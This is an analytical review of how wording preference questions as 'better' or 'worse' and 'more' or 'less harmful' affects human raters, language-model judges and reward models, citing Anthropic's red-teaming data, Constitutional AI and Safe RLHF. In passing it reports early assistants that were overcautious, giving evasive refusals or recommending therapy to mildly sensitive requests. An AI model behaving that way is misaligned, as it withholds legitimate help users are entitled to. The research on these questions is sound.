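Suppose a user asks how to take ibuprofen for a sore back. One response explains the dose, the gap between doses, the daily limit and why to take it with food, but omits the warning that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people who take blood thinners. The other response is two sentences long and sends the user to a pharmacist, who can check for interactions with other medicines. Suppose also that four groups of 100 raters see the pair, and each group answers one question.

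| Question | Picked the detailed answer | Picked the short answer | Winner in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | 80 | 20 | Detailed |
| Which is less helpful? | 20 | 80 | Detailed |
| Which is more harmful? | 70 | 30 | Short |
| Which is less harmful? | 30 | 70 | Short |

As with the shower-head pair, complementarity applies only within a criterion. A rater can think the detailed answer teaches the user more and is also more likely to hurt someone, so it is consistent to label that answer more helpful and the other less harmful.

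No rater in the example weighs anything differently from one question to the next, and within either criterion the shares choosing and rejecting the detailed answer add up to exactly 100%. But the share picking it as more helpful and the share picking it as more harmful add up to 150%, far more than the 119% in Shafir's custody problem. Because the detailed answer is also an enriched option, someone looking for Shafir's effect in preference data could easily mistake this result for evidence of the compatibility hypothesis.

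### Asking for the more harmful response

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model and choose between two responses at every turn. In one task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to make the model behave badly (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response. A reward model has to score the better response higher, so the response a red-teamer picked is labeled as the worse one. Anthropic collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

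The developers asked for the more harmful response so that red-teamers could fully exploit the model's weaknesses. Each conversation continued from the picked response, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse.

Asking for the more harmful response instead of the less harmful one can therefore change the data even if every rater is perfectly consistent. The two picks send the conversation in different directions, so raters compare different responses from the second turn onwards. A conversation typically had about four comparisons, so roughly three-quarters of the data came after the first pick.

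Bai and colleagues think this choice damaged training because, beyond the first turn, the models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like, such as explaining why the request is harmful and talking the user out of it. Earlier in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed training that emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. They advised others to have raters pick responses that move the conversation in a better direction.

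But in early versions of the task, red-teamers occasionally found it confusing to pick the least harmful response while trying to provoke harm, and this often led to errors in the data. In Chen's experiments, people made more mistakes when asked which option to reject, whereas here the confusing question asked for the better response. Bai and colleagues mention the confusion in a footnote without an error rate, so the size of the problem is unknown.

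### How much the criteria conflict

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and red-teaming data, always with 42,000 comparisons. A model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, which means it usually preferred the response that the other data's labels marked as the loser.

Careless answers to the "more harmful" question can't easily explain why a helpfulness model's accuracy falls below 50%. If the two criteria favoured the same responses, most red-teamers would have had to reverse their answers by mistake to produce that result.

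The result doesn't show that raters would give opposite labels to the same pair, because the two tasks had different prompts. A model trained on ordinary requests can learn to score a full answer above a refusal, which is right when someone asks for a recipe but wrong when they ask for help robbing a bank. Bai and colleagues suggest that a model trained on both kinds of data may learn to identify the kind of request and score the response accordingly. Larger models handled the mixture better. When the red-teaming data had ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest.

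*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) removed the difference in prompts by collecting both judgments on the same pairs. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the two responses separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers illustrate the conflict with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". They expect a complete, well-organised answer to win on helpfulness, and a refusal that explains the legal risks to win on harmlessness.

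The team also had crowdworkers give a single overall preference for responses from the first round of the project. Raters agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness, 66.53% on safety and 61.65% on the overall preference. Raters choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

The ibuprofen example shows how combining the criteria can reduce agreement. Two raters picked at random would agree 68% of the time on which answer is more helpful (0.8² + 0.2²) and 58% of the time on which is more harmful. If raters differ over how much the missing warning matters, they might split 55 to 45 on which answer is better overall. Two of them would then agree only about half the time, even though a clear majority picks the same answer on each criterion separately.

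In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected a larger dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as overall preferences. Models trained on the separate labels improved more. For example, when the researchers trained the same starting model on each kind of label, the version trained on separate labels beat the original on harmlessness 92.5% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the version trained on overall labels. On helpfulness, the figures were 87.8% and 82.5%. But the researchers also used a different training method for each kind of label, so the labels may not be the only cause.

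### Reading the polarity from a dataset

You can't tell which question raters answered from how a dataset stores its labels. Dai and colleagues say their raters ranked responses on harmlessness. Their harm data still lists the more harmful response as the winner, because they used it to train a cost model that gives more harmful responses higher scores. Ji and colleagues use the same convention.

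Researchers can also reverse labels without asking raters a new question. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, swapped the winners and losers in the PKU-SafeRLHF data to train unhelpful and harmful models. They then subtracted the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's to isolate the changes that make a model more helpful, and did the same for harmlessness. Swapping labels is a reasonable way to train a model towards the opposite of the recorded labels. But the swapped labels match what raters would have said to "which is less helpful?" only if complementarity holds, which the method doesn't test.

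### The wording after 2022

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up to Anthropic's earlier work, changed the wording of the harm question. It kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced the human raters for harm with a language model. For each pair, the model received one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. One begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" Six of the 16 use the phrase "less harmful", the others name qualities such as being more ethical, more polite or most harmless, and none tells the model to pick the worse response.

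The new models were almost never evasive, whereas the earlier ones had often answered sensitive questions with lines like "I can't answer that". *Constitutional AI* attributes this mainly to the old instructions, under which workers simply picked the more harmless response and so probably favoured evasive answers. A footnote adds that asking workers to pick the more harmful response at each step may also have contributed. These two descriptions of the old question are opposites, perhaps because the earlier project worded the question differently when collecting training data and when comparing finished models.

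The developers also changed what human raters counted as harmless when testing the new models. If two responses were similarly harmless, raters now had to prefer the thoughtful, transparent one to the evasive one. The gap in harmlessness between the model trained only on helpfulness and the one trained on both criteria was much smaller than before. The developers attribute this to the new instruction, but they had also switched to a different supplier of raters, which could also have narrowed the gap.

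More recent guides usually ask which response is better, as the 2025 and 2026 scales in earlier sections do. Wang and colleagues filtered out unsafe prompts and responses, so their raters rarely had to weigh serious harm.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, asks raters to score harmlessness, with higher scores for safer responses. Its guide says a bare refusal should always score 0 unless it offers a meaningful next step, suggestion or attempt to reduce harm, and that scores of 2 or 3 require a thorough explanation. The guide's reason is that a plain refusal doesn't contribute helpfully to the conversation, so "harmless" here includes some helpfulness. Helpfulness and harmlessness would probably conflict less often under this guide than under one that gives full marks to any refusal.

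The older "more harmful" labels are still used in training, even if current guides have changed. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses both Anthropic's 2022 data and part of PKU-SafeRLHF in its experiments.

### When neither response does harm

If both responses are harmless, neither "Which is more harmful?" nor "Which is less harmful?" has a good answer. Raters who can't mark a tie have to guess or use another criterion, such as tone or helpfulness.

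Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous, and both responses refuse. One is a single line, and the other is warm, explains the danger in some detail and suggests where to get help. Raters asked for the less harmful response might pick the longer refusal because it is kinder, and those asked for the more harmful one might also pick it because it describes the danger. The longer refusal would then have a complementarity sum above 100% on a single criterion, which would be a real polarity effect.

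Some datasets have ways to limit this problem. In the helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues told workers to choose a button near the middle if two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful. The red-teaming interface was very similar, and the developers left out comparisons with the weakest preference, which removes some of the pairs that raters found hard to separate. Dai and colleagues recorded whether each response was safe, so researchers can identify pairs in which neither response did harm. Liang and colleagues compared their own method with one that uses such labels to train on helpfulness when both responses are safe and on harmlessness otherwise.

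These pairs could account for much of the disagreement about harm. If, hypothetically, 40% of pairs had no harmful response and raters guessed on those, agreement of about 78% on the remaining pairs would produce the overall 66.5% that Dai and colleagues found for safety. Researchers could use the safety marks to calculate agreement separately for each kind of pair.

Raters also disagree about refusals when asked which response they prefer overall. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. In about 39% of the comparisons, raters disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. The researchers examined samples of these disagreements by hand and listed the causes, often more than one per pair. In the MultiPref sample, 20% of the disagreements were between two refusals and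 5% were between a refusal and an answer.

One prompt asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused, and the other called the question fascinating and started to answer it. Two careful raters could prefer different responses if one saw the request as fiction and the other saw it as a political threat.

The same analysis of another dataset, HelpSteer2, found no disagreements when both responses were refusals and 4% when one was a refusal and the other an answer. The difference may come from the kinds of prompts each dataset contains. Both sets of percentages are rough because the samples are small. No group was asked which refusal is worse, so the percentages also can't show whether raters would agree more on that question.

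### Separating criterion from polarity

The ibuprofen example can also show what is missing from the existing data. Let h be the share of raters who pick the detailed answer as more helpful, s the share who pick it as less harmful, and k the share who don't pick it when asked for the more harmful answer. The gap between the helpfulness labels and the reversed harm labels is

h − k = (h − s) + (s − k)

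The first bracketed term is the part of the gap that comes from the criterion, and the second is the part that comes from polarity. In the example, h is 80%, and s and k are both 30%, so the whole 50-point gap comes from the criterion. If s were 45% instead, 35 points would come from the criterion and 15 from polarity. The gap is 50 points in both cases, so h and k alone aren't enough to work out the split.

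The main datasets each lack at least one of the comparisons needed.

| Source | Helpfulness judgment | Harm judgment | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Humans pick the more helpful response | Humans pick the more harmful response | Prompts, workers' goals, course of the conversation |
| *Constitutional AI* | Humans pick the more helpful response | A language model picks the less harmful or more ethical response | Prompts, type of judge |
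| Dai and colleagues | Humans rank helpfulness | Humans rank harmlessness | None, since both judgments cover the same pairs |

Comparing the harm labels in the first two rows doesn't isolate the effect of polarity, because both the judge and the instructions changed, with a language model replacing the human judge. The third row is the best evidence about the criterion, but the raters there ranked harmlessness only once for each pair, so it can't show a polarity effect.

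The worse-than-chance results are therefore mostly due to the criterion and the prompts. Polarity may have contributed to the evasive models and the red-teamers' mistakes and could also affect choices between two refusals, but the available data can't show how much.

Measuring it would take the experiment proposed earlier for "better" and "worse", with "less harmful" and "more harmful" as the two questions. Both groups would have to see the same fixed pairs, because otherwise their picks would lead to different conversations. If s is 45% and k is 30%, about 160 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference on a single pair.

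## Do language-model judges give matching answers when asked for the worse response?

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to compare responses in place of a human rater. Anthropic used one to produce the harm labels in *Constitutional AI*. Judges are easier to test than people because they can answer each question in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the other, whereas someone who has just picked the better of two responses knows which one is left. Few researchers have asked judges to pick the worse response, and most of those who did measured something other than whether the two answers match.

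### Asking for the worse answer on JudgeBench

Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) ran the most direct test in *GRP*, short for goal-reversed prompting, which asks a judge for the worse answer instead of the better one. Their prompt tells the judge to "evaluate which assistant's answer is worse". The judge ends with "Assistant A is worse" or "Assistant B is worse", followed by a code that puts the winner first, so a judge that rejects A also writes "B>A". They compare the method to checking a maths answer by working backwards to the question.

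They used JudgeBench, a test set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another 270. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and scored a point only if it was right both times. A judge that flips a coin would score 25%, and one that always names the first answer would score zero.

With the long prompt, the judge first wrote its own answer, then looked for mistakes in the two answers it was judging and considered whether they were helpful, relevant and concise. The short prompt contained little more than the question and the verdict format.

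| Test | Judge | Asked for better | Asked for worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, 350 pairs | GPT-4o | 61.71% | 66.23% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.00% | 66.00% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.14% | 59.43% |
| Short prompt, 350 pairs | GPT-4o | 47.14% | 51.43% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.57% | 53.14% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.78% | 52.57% |
| Long prompt, 270 pairs | GPT-4o | 52.22% | 52.96% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.22% | 44.07% |
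| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.57% | 58.57% |

All nine scores are higher when the judge looks for the worse answer. Song and colleagues conclude that the method significantly improves judging, but they report no significance tests. With 350 pairs, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so most of the gains are within two standard errors of a single score. The gains also varied by subject. On the 56 maths questions, Claude's number of correct answers rose from 34 to 43, while GPT-4o's fell from 41 to 40.

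Both prompts covered the same pairs, so the fairer test is to count the pairs on which the outcome changed. Claude gained 21 pairs with the long prompt, from 210 to 231. A net gain of that size is statistically significant only if the outcome changed on fewer than about 115 pairs. The limit is about 60 pairs for GPT-4o and 16 for Gemini. Song and colleagues don't report how many outcomes changed.

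Another problem is that Song and colleagues got Claude's baselines for the long prompt by re-scoring verdicts from earlier research, counting ties as wrong. Their own reversed prompt has no tie option, so a judge that can't tell which of two answers is better has to guess, and it will guess right in both orders a quarter of the time. If the earlier run had produced 84 ties, guessing alone would account for the 21 extra pairs.

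Some of the published percentages are also impossible. GPT-4o's reversed score on the 42 coding questions is 63.81%, but 26 correct answers would give 61.90% and 27 would give 64.29%. That error hardly affects the total, but the errors for Gemini matter more. Its short-prompt baseline of 47.78% is 129 out of 270, although that test had 350 pairs. Its baseline on the second set, 52.57%, is 184 out of 350, although that test had 270. Both figures would fit if they had been swapped by accident, in which case Gemini gained nothing from the reversed question with the short prompt.

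### Accuracy is not agreement

Song and colleagues report how often each question gave the right answer, but not how often the two questions gave the same answer. Claude was right on 60% of pairs under one question and 66% under the other. It could have been right under both on anywhere from 26% to 60% of pairs, and so right under only one on anywhere from 6% to 74%.

The scores do provide evidence against frequent reversal errors. If Claude had answered backwards 24% of the time, the rate that best fits the 2021 replication of Shafir's study, its score would have fallen from 60% to about 40%. The verdict format may have helped prevent these errors, because a judge that writes "Assistant A is worse" must then write that B beats A, which reminds it what the question means.

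The gain could plausibly be real, because a judge asked for the worse answer may look harder for mistakes, which should help on a test in which one answer contains a mistake. As with human raters, the same habit could change the labels on pairs like the shower-head one. So asking for the worse answer could raise accuracy on JudgeBench even if the two questions give substantially different labels on pairs in which both answers have merits and faults.

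### Which answers are correct, and which are incorrect?

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, compared the answers to opposite questions. They gave a model a problem and a list of possible answers, and asked it to output the correct ones and, separately, the incorrect ones. A consistent model would include each option in exactly one of the two outputs.

To measure the mismatch, they removed the options that the model had called incorrect and compared the remainder with the options it had called correct. The comparison uses F1, which for two sets is

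F1 = 2 × (options in both sets) / (options in the first set + options in the second set)

The inconsistency score is 100 × (1 − F1), so 0 means the sets match exactly and 100 means they have nothing in common.

One of their problems asks for the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000. The options are 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, and the correct answer is 9. The first two rows of the table are invented, and the third shows what GPT-4 answered.

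| Called correct | Called incorrect | Left over | F1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7, 8, 10, 11 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10, 11 | 7, 8, 9 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 9 | 9, 10, 11 | 7, 8 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-4 contradicted itself by calling 9 both correct and incorrect. The model in the second row never put the same option on both lists, but it still scored 50 because it left out some of the wrong answers. The score is therefore not the percentage of questions on which a model contradicts itself.

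Ahn and Yin tested six models on about 9,000 problems: 5,000 school maths problems, 2,985 college-level ones, and 1,049 that required finding the right equation for a passage of a scientific paper. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 scored 39.98, Qwen2.5 60.18, Mixtral 68.73, Llama 3.3 72.92, Falcon 74.63 and Llama 3 79.55. Some of the gap between GPT-4 and the others is unrelated to logic, because the open models often ignored the requested format or stopped before answering, and a model that gives no answer to either question scores 100.

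It's also unclear how much of each score is noise. Each model's average over thousands of problems moved by less than a point across five repeats, but the model could still have answered particular problems differently each time. To measure that, Ahn and Yin would have needed to apply their formula to two runs of the same question. They did count how many different answers each model gave over five runs of the "correct" question, but reported this on a different scale, so we can't tell from their results how far the scores are above the noise.

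They suspect that the models have trouble with negation. Models that made more errors on CondaQA, a reading test about negated statements, tended to have higher inconsistency scores (a correlation of 0.67). With six models, however, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. Weaker models also do worse on most tests, so errors on a test unrelated to negation might correlate with inconsistency just as strongly.

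The best evidence for the negation account is an experiment on GPT-4. Ahn and Yin added a sentence to the "incorrect" question explaining that incorrect options "are simply the options different from the correct ones", and the inconsistency score on the school maths problems fell. It also fell when they showed GPT-4 the reasoning behind each option. A model that needed the added sentence had not been treating the two questions as opposites. Chen's practice question for people, described earlier, had a similar purpose.

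Asking both questions can also help. Ahn and Yin kept only the answers that GPT-4 called correct under one question and did not call incorrect under the other. This beat taking the most common of several answers by 1.0 to 2.5 points, depending on the problem set. Results for Llama 3 were mixed, and its accuracy fell sharply when it was asked only the "incorrect" question. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that the reversed question did not harm strong models, though they tested no weak ones.

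### Why a list of answers differs from a preference pair

"Correct" and "incorrect" describe each option by itself, while "better" and "worse" compare two options. If both responses in a pair are wrong, a model should call both incorrect and still pick one as worse. The two questions in Ahn and Yin's test also let the model name any number of options, so it can fail by leaving some out, which can't happen when a judge must name one of two responses. GPT-4's inconsistency score tended to rise as the number of options went from two to five, so scores on longer lists probably exaggerate the problem for pairs.

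If a problem has a right answer and the model knows it, the model has a decisive reason to answer both questions consistently. In a preference pair such as the long and short shower-head responses, the answer depends on how much weight the judge gives to merits and faults, and under the compatibility hypothesis the question can change those weights. A judge could therefore be perfectly consistent about maths and still reverse its preference between those two responses.

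### Tests in which the wording affected the result

Reversing a question can make a consistent judge look inconsistent if the scoring doesn't account for the reversal. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) measured how often a judge gives the same verdict when the question is reworded. In the first version, one wording asked whether a response was factually correct, and another asked whether it contained factual errors. A judge that considered the response accurate should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, but the scoring counted those answers as a disagreement.

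All nine judges disagreed with themselves on about 37% of the factual pairs. A judge that understood every question and never changed its mind could have had the same rate, because its answer would change when the question was reversed. The five wordings make ten possible pairs, four of which include the reversed wording. If the 125 test items were spread evenly across those pairs, 50 of them (40%) would include it. A check for equivalent meaning removed six items, and if all six were among those 50, 44 of the remaining 119 (37%) would include it.

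Bellibatlu has since withdrawn the data behind the first version, but still concludes that a rate that is the same for every model comes from the benchmark, not the models. If anything, the figure suggests the judges seldom made reversal errors, because a judge that misread the reversed wording would have answered "yes" twice and appeared to agree with itself.

Another flaw in the first version was that the right answer always came first in the pairwise tasks. Eight of the nine judges answered "A" every time. Their verdicts matched perfectly across wordings, but that could have been because they recognized the right answer or because they always picked the first option.

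The rebuilt benchmark has 25 judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and shows each pair in both orders. Bellibatlu also repeats one wording unchanged to measure how often a judge changes its verdict on an identical prompt. On preference pairs, a new wording lowered agreement by an average of 4.5 points beyond that noise, ranging from almost nothing to about 13 points. All the wordings now have the same polarity, so the benchmark no longer tests polarity, but it does provide a baseline. If asking for the worse response changes about as many verdicts as rephrasing "which is better?", the change of direction has no effect of its own.

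A model's answer may also shift towards the comparative word in the question. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave six models 300 problems that compared how much time or money two people spent. The models had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. The numbers in each problem stayed the same, but some prompts contained the word "more", "less" or "equal", in a question or in a remark about one of the people.

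Shafiei and colleagues measured how often each model erred in a given direction, such as answering "more" when "more" was wrong. Prompts containing "more" increased those errors for most models, and prompts containing "less" increased wrong "less" answers. Prompts containing "equal" made some models wrongly answer "equal" up to 94% of the time, although they rarely did so with a neutral prompt. The wording affected GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than the smaller models, and letting the models reason first reduced its effect.

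Judges that pick between A and B can't drift in this way, because the question doesn't suggest either letter. This drift could occur if a developer asked "Is A better than B?" in one condition and "Is A worse than B?" in the other. A judge that drifted towards the word in the question would call A better in the first condition and worse in the second, so A's complementarity sum would exceed 100% regardless of A's quality.

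The main study in *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found that a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its later ones, and that a history of "no" affects them more than a history of "yes". To test whether this came from the word "no" or from the idea of rejecting something, Temkit reversed the yes/no question. For 21 pieces of code, two small models answered either "Is this code production-ready?" or "Should this code be rejected?"

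If the word mattered, "no" histories should have had the stronger pull under both questions. For GPT-4.1 Nano they did, although the ratio of the "no" pull to the "yes" pull fell from 1.41 to 1.12 when the question asked about rejection. For Llama 3.2 3B, the ratio fell from 1.11 to 0.98, so the "yes" histories, which were now full of rejections, had a slightly stronger pull. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Temkit calls the result exploratory. The analysis compares the pull of the histories, so it doesn't show whether a judge that approves a piece of code under one question also declines to reject it under the other. The two questions also aren't exact opposites, since a reviewer may think that code isn't ready for production and ask for changes without rejecting it.

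### What a clean test needs

A clean test would ask for both the better and the worse response on the same preference pairs and compare the verdicts, not just the scores. The two questions should differ only in the word "better" or "worse". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares two ways of reversing a moral question, changing "approve" to "oppose" and recasting the whole question, and notes that neither gives a perfect logical opposite. "Better" and "worse" are close to opposites if the judge can't call a tie. "Not better" would be a poor substitute for "worse" because, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can sound as though the questioner expects a "yes".

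The judge should answer in a fresh conversation each time, because having already named the better response might influence its choice of the worse one. In Temkit's main experiment, a history of earlier verdicts changed the usual answer in 15.3% of the cases tested.

Each pair also has to appear in both orders, because a habit of picking the first option distorts the sums, as it may have done in the custody problem. If a judge answers "A" 10% of the time regardless of content and is otherwise consistent, the first response's complementarity sum is 110%. Swapping the responses lowers that response's sum to 90%, so the average over both orders is 100%. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) swaps responses this way, changing only their positions and not what the letters mean.

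Language-model judges need repeat runs as much as human raters do. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared the same pairs of responses repeatedly, and its flip rate ranged from 0% on some questions to 46% on a coding question. When the flip rate is that high, asking once for the better response and once for the worse gives almost no evidence about whether the two prompts produce different preferences.

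The table lists four versions of the question, with the disagreement rates that Bellibatlu found for Gemini 3.7 Flash on preference pairs.

| Second question | What a different verdict from "which is better?" could reflect | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same question again | Noise | 1.2% |
| "Better", in other words | Noise and wording | 3.1% |
| "Worse" | Noise, wording and polarity | Not tested |
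| "Worse", in other words | The same, as a check on the choice of words | Not tested |

Counting disagreements works well for a judge this steady, but it can miss a large effect on a judge that often changes its mind. If p is the chance that the judge favours a response when asked for the better one, and q is the chance that it keeps the response when asked for the worse one, then the disagreement beyond noise is

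(p − q)²

For the shower-head pair, with p at 60% and q at 45%, the two questions would disagree 51% of the time, and repeats of the same question would disagree almost 49% of the time. The difference is only 2.25 points, yet the majority label would reverse. An experimenter should therefore estimate p and q directly, either from many runs or from the probability that the judge assigns to each letter before it answers, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* does.

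The pairs should be the same kinds as in the human-rater experiment proposed earlier, including a few with an obvious answer to catch reversal errors.

If rewording the question changes 3% of verdicts and asking for the worse response changes 8%, about 320 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four versions of the question and two orders, that takes 2,560 judge calls. The first version of *JudgeSense* used 26,924 calls and cost about $11.55, so testing a judge that answers in a word or two would cost roughly a dollar. Judges that reason before answering cost more, and repeat runs would multiply the cost, but the experiment would still be far cheaper than the $20,000 estimate for human raters.

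Nobody appears to have published such a test on the judges of 2026. The models that Song and colleagues and Ahn and Yin used are generations old, and newer models may handle a reversed question better, as GPT-4 handled it better than Llama 3. But progress on other weaknesses has been uneven. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests, on such things as the order, length and tone of the responses, on judges including GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o.

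## How does the wording change a reward model trained on the labels?

Nobody appears to have trained two reward models on the same pairs of responses, one on answers to "which is better?" and the other on answers to "which is worse?". But most reward models use the same formula, so we can derive what a model would learn from each set of labels, given some assumptions about raters. No experiment has confirmed these results on a trained reward model.

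### From labels to scores

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from pairwise comparisons. Each response has a score, r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the log odds of winning, where p is A's winning share.

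Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. The usual loss, given in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the winner, averaged over all labels. If 60% of the labels favour A over B, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 0.4 higher than B's, which gives A a 60% chance of winning.

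The reward model's loss depends only on which response is labeled better. "B is worse" and "A is better" become the same training example, so the question's wording can affect the model only by changing which response gets that label.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to train the chatbot without a separate reward model. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, set out the substitution that makes this possible:

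r = β × ln(probability of the response now / probability before training)

The probabilities are the chatbot's chances of writing that response, and the developer sets the constant β. A score gap between two responses therefore multiplies the chatbot's odds of writing one instead of the other by e^(gap/β). Standard RLHF penalises the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour, and in theory it gives the same result.

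### If raters weigh merits and faults differently

Suppose the long shower-head response has 2 more units each of good and bad features than the short one, and that the compatibility hypothesis holds with the weights below.

| Question | Weight on good | Weight on bad | Long response's lead | Long response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4 | 60% |
| Which is worse? | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4 | 40% |

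About 60% of raters pick the long response when asked for the better one, and 60% pick it when asked for the worse one. The two shares add up to about 120%, close to the 119% in Shafir's custody problem. A reward model scores the long response 0.4 above the short one if it is trained on the "better" labels, and 0.4 below if it is trained on the "worse" labels. If half the labels come from each question, the two responses win equally often and the reward model scores them equally.

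A reward gap of 0.4 is small, but training a chatbot can magnify its effect. With β at 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of the favored response by e^4, or about 55. If the chatbot originally wrote the two responses equally often, then at the theoretical end point it would write the long one 98% of the time after training on "better" labels and 2% of the time after training on "worse" labels. Real training may stop well short of that point. Labels from a majority of three raters would widen the gap from 0.4 to 0.6.

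A real reward model generalizes from many pairs, so it would learn the weights and apply them to unlabeled responses. Under "better", one unit of bad features cancels 0.8 units of good ones. Under "worse", it cancels 1.25 units. The two reward models therefore disagree about which of two responses is better when one response's extra merits are between 0.8 and 1.25 times its extra faults.

That range covers pairs in which one answer is long but has a serious error and the other is short and safe. The long answer might be a full guide to taking ibuprofen that omits a warning, or a program with many features and a security hole. If one response has better merits and no extra faults, both reward models rank it first. Nobody knows how many pairs in real preference data fall inside the range, but raters tend to favour length. In the human votes that Bellibatlu used to build the preference pairs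 in *JudgeSense*, raters chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Asking for the worse response might lower that figure, but nobody has tried it.

The tie from mixed labels may not appear in practice either. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every rater's label, including the conflicting ones, and the models predicted reward gaps about as wide on disputed pairs as on pairs with high agreement. Those raters had all answered the same question. If mixing the two questions had the same effect, the reward model would clearly favour one response even though its labels were evenly split.

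### If "worse" only makes answers noisier

Accentuation and reversal errors both move the log odds towards zero without changing their sign. The table starts from a pair in which 80% of raters pick the same response as better. It separately applies the two figures that fit the 2021 replication, log odds cut to 43% of their value or 24% of raters answering backwards. It also includes the compatibility example for comparison.

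| Cause of the mismatch | Gap from "better" labels | Gap from "worse" labels | Gap from an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights (compatibility) | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Weaker discrimination (accentuation) | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 24% reversal errors | 1.39 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

Weaker discrimination shrinks every gap by the same proportion, so a developer with only "worse" labels could cancel the effect by reducing β by that proportion. More individual labels would still be wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* calculates how often labels favour the truly better response, given the raters' ability and how much the responses vary in quality.

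In one case from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), 84% of labels are right. Cutting the raters' discrimination to 43% would lower that to about 72%.

Reversal errors shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If 24% of raters answer backwards, no response can win more than 76% of the time, so no gap can exceed 1.15. A pair that 99% of attentive raters agree on would get a gap of 1.12 instead of 4.6. The reward model would then score a disastrous response only somewhat lower than a mediocre one.

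The ranking stays the same in both cases as long as all the labels answer the same question. It may change if the developer combines criteria when one question asked for the better response and another asked for the worse, as in the datasets that record which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. Suppose one response is 1 unit ahead on helpfulness and 1.5 units behind on harmlessness, and the developer adds the two scores. The response should lose by 0.5. If the "more harmful" question shrinks the harmlessness gap to 43% of its true size, the response wins by about 0.36.

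### Why swapping the order doesn't help

Suppose position bias adds 0.3 to the log odds of picking the first response, and the weights are the same as in the compatibility example. The table shows the results when raters see the pair in both orders.

| Measure for the long response | Shown first | Shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share picking it as better | 67% | 52% | 60% |
| Share keeping it when asked for the worse | 33% | 48% | 40% |

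Averaging over the two orders removes the position bias, because that bias favors a place on the screen and so helps each response once. The 20-point gap between the questions remains, because the effect of the wording depends on the response's merits and faults, which don't change with the order.

In Bellibatlu's rebuilt benchmark, rewording also changed some verdicts, even though the judges saw the responses in both orders. But the loss on preference pairs did not reliably exceed a two-point threshold after allowing for similarities between models from the same company.

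### The nearest measurements

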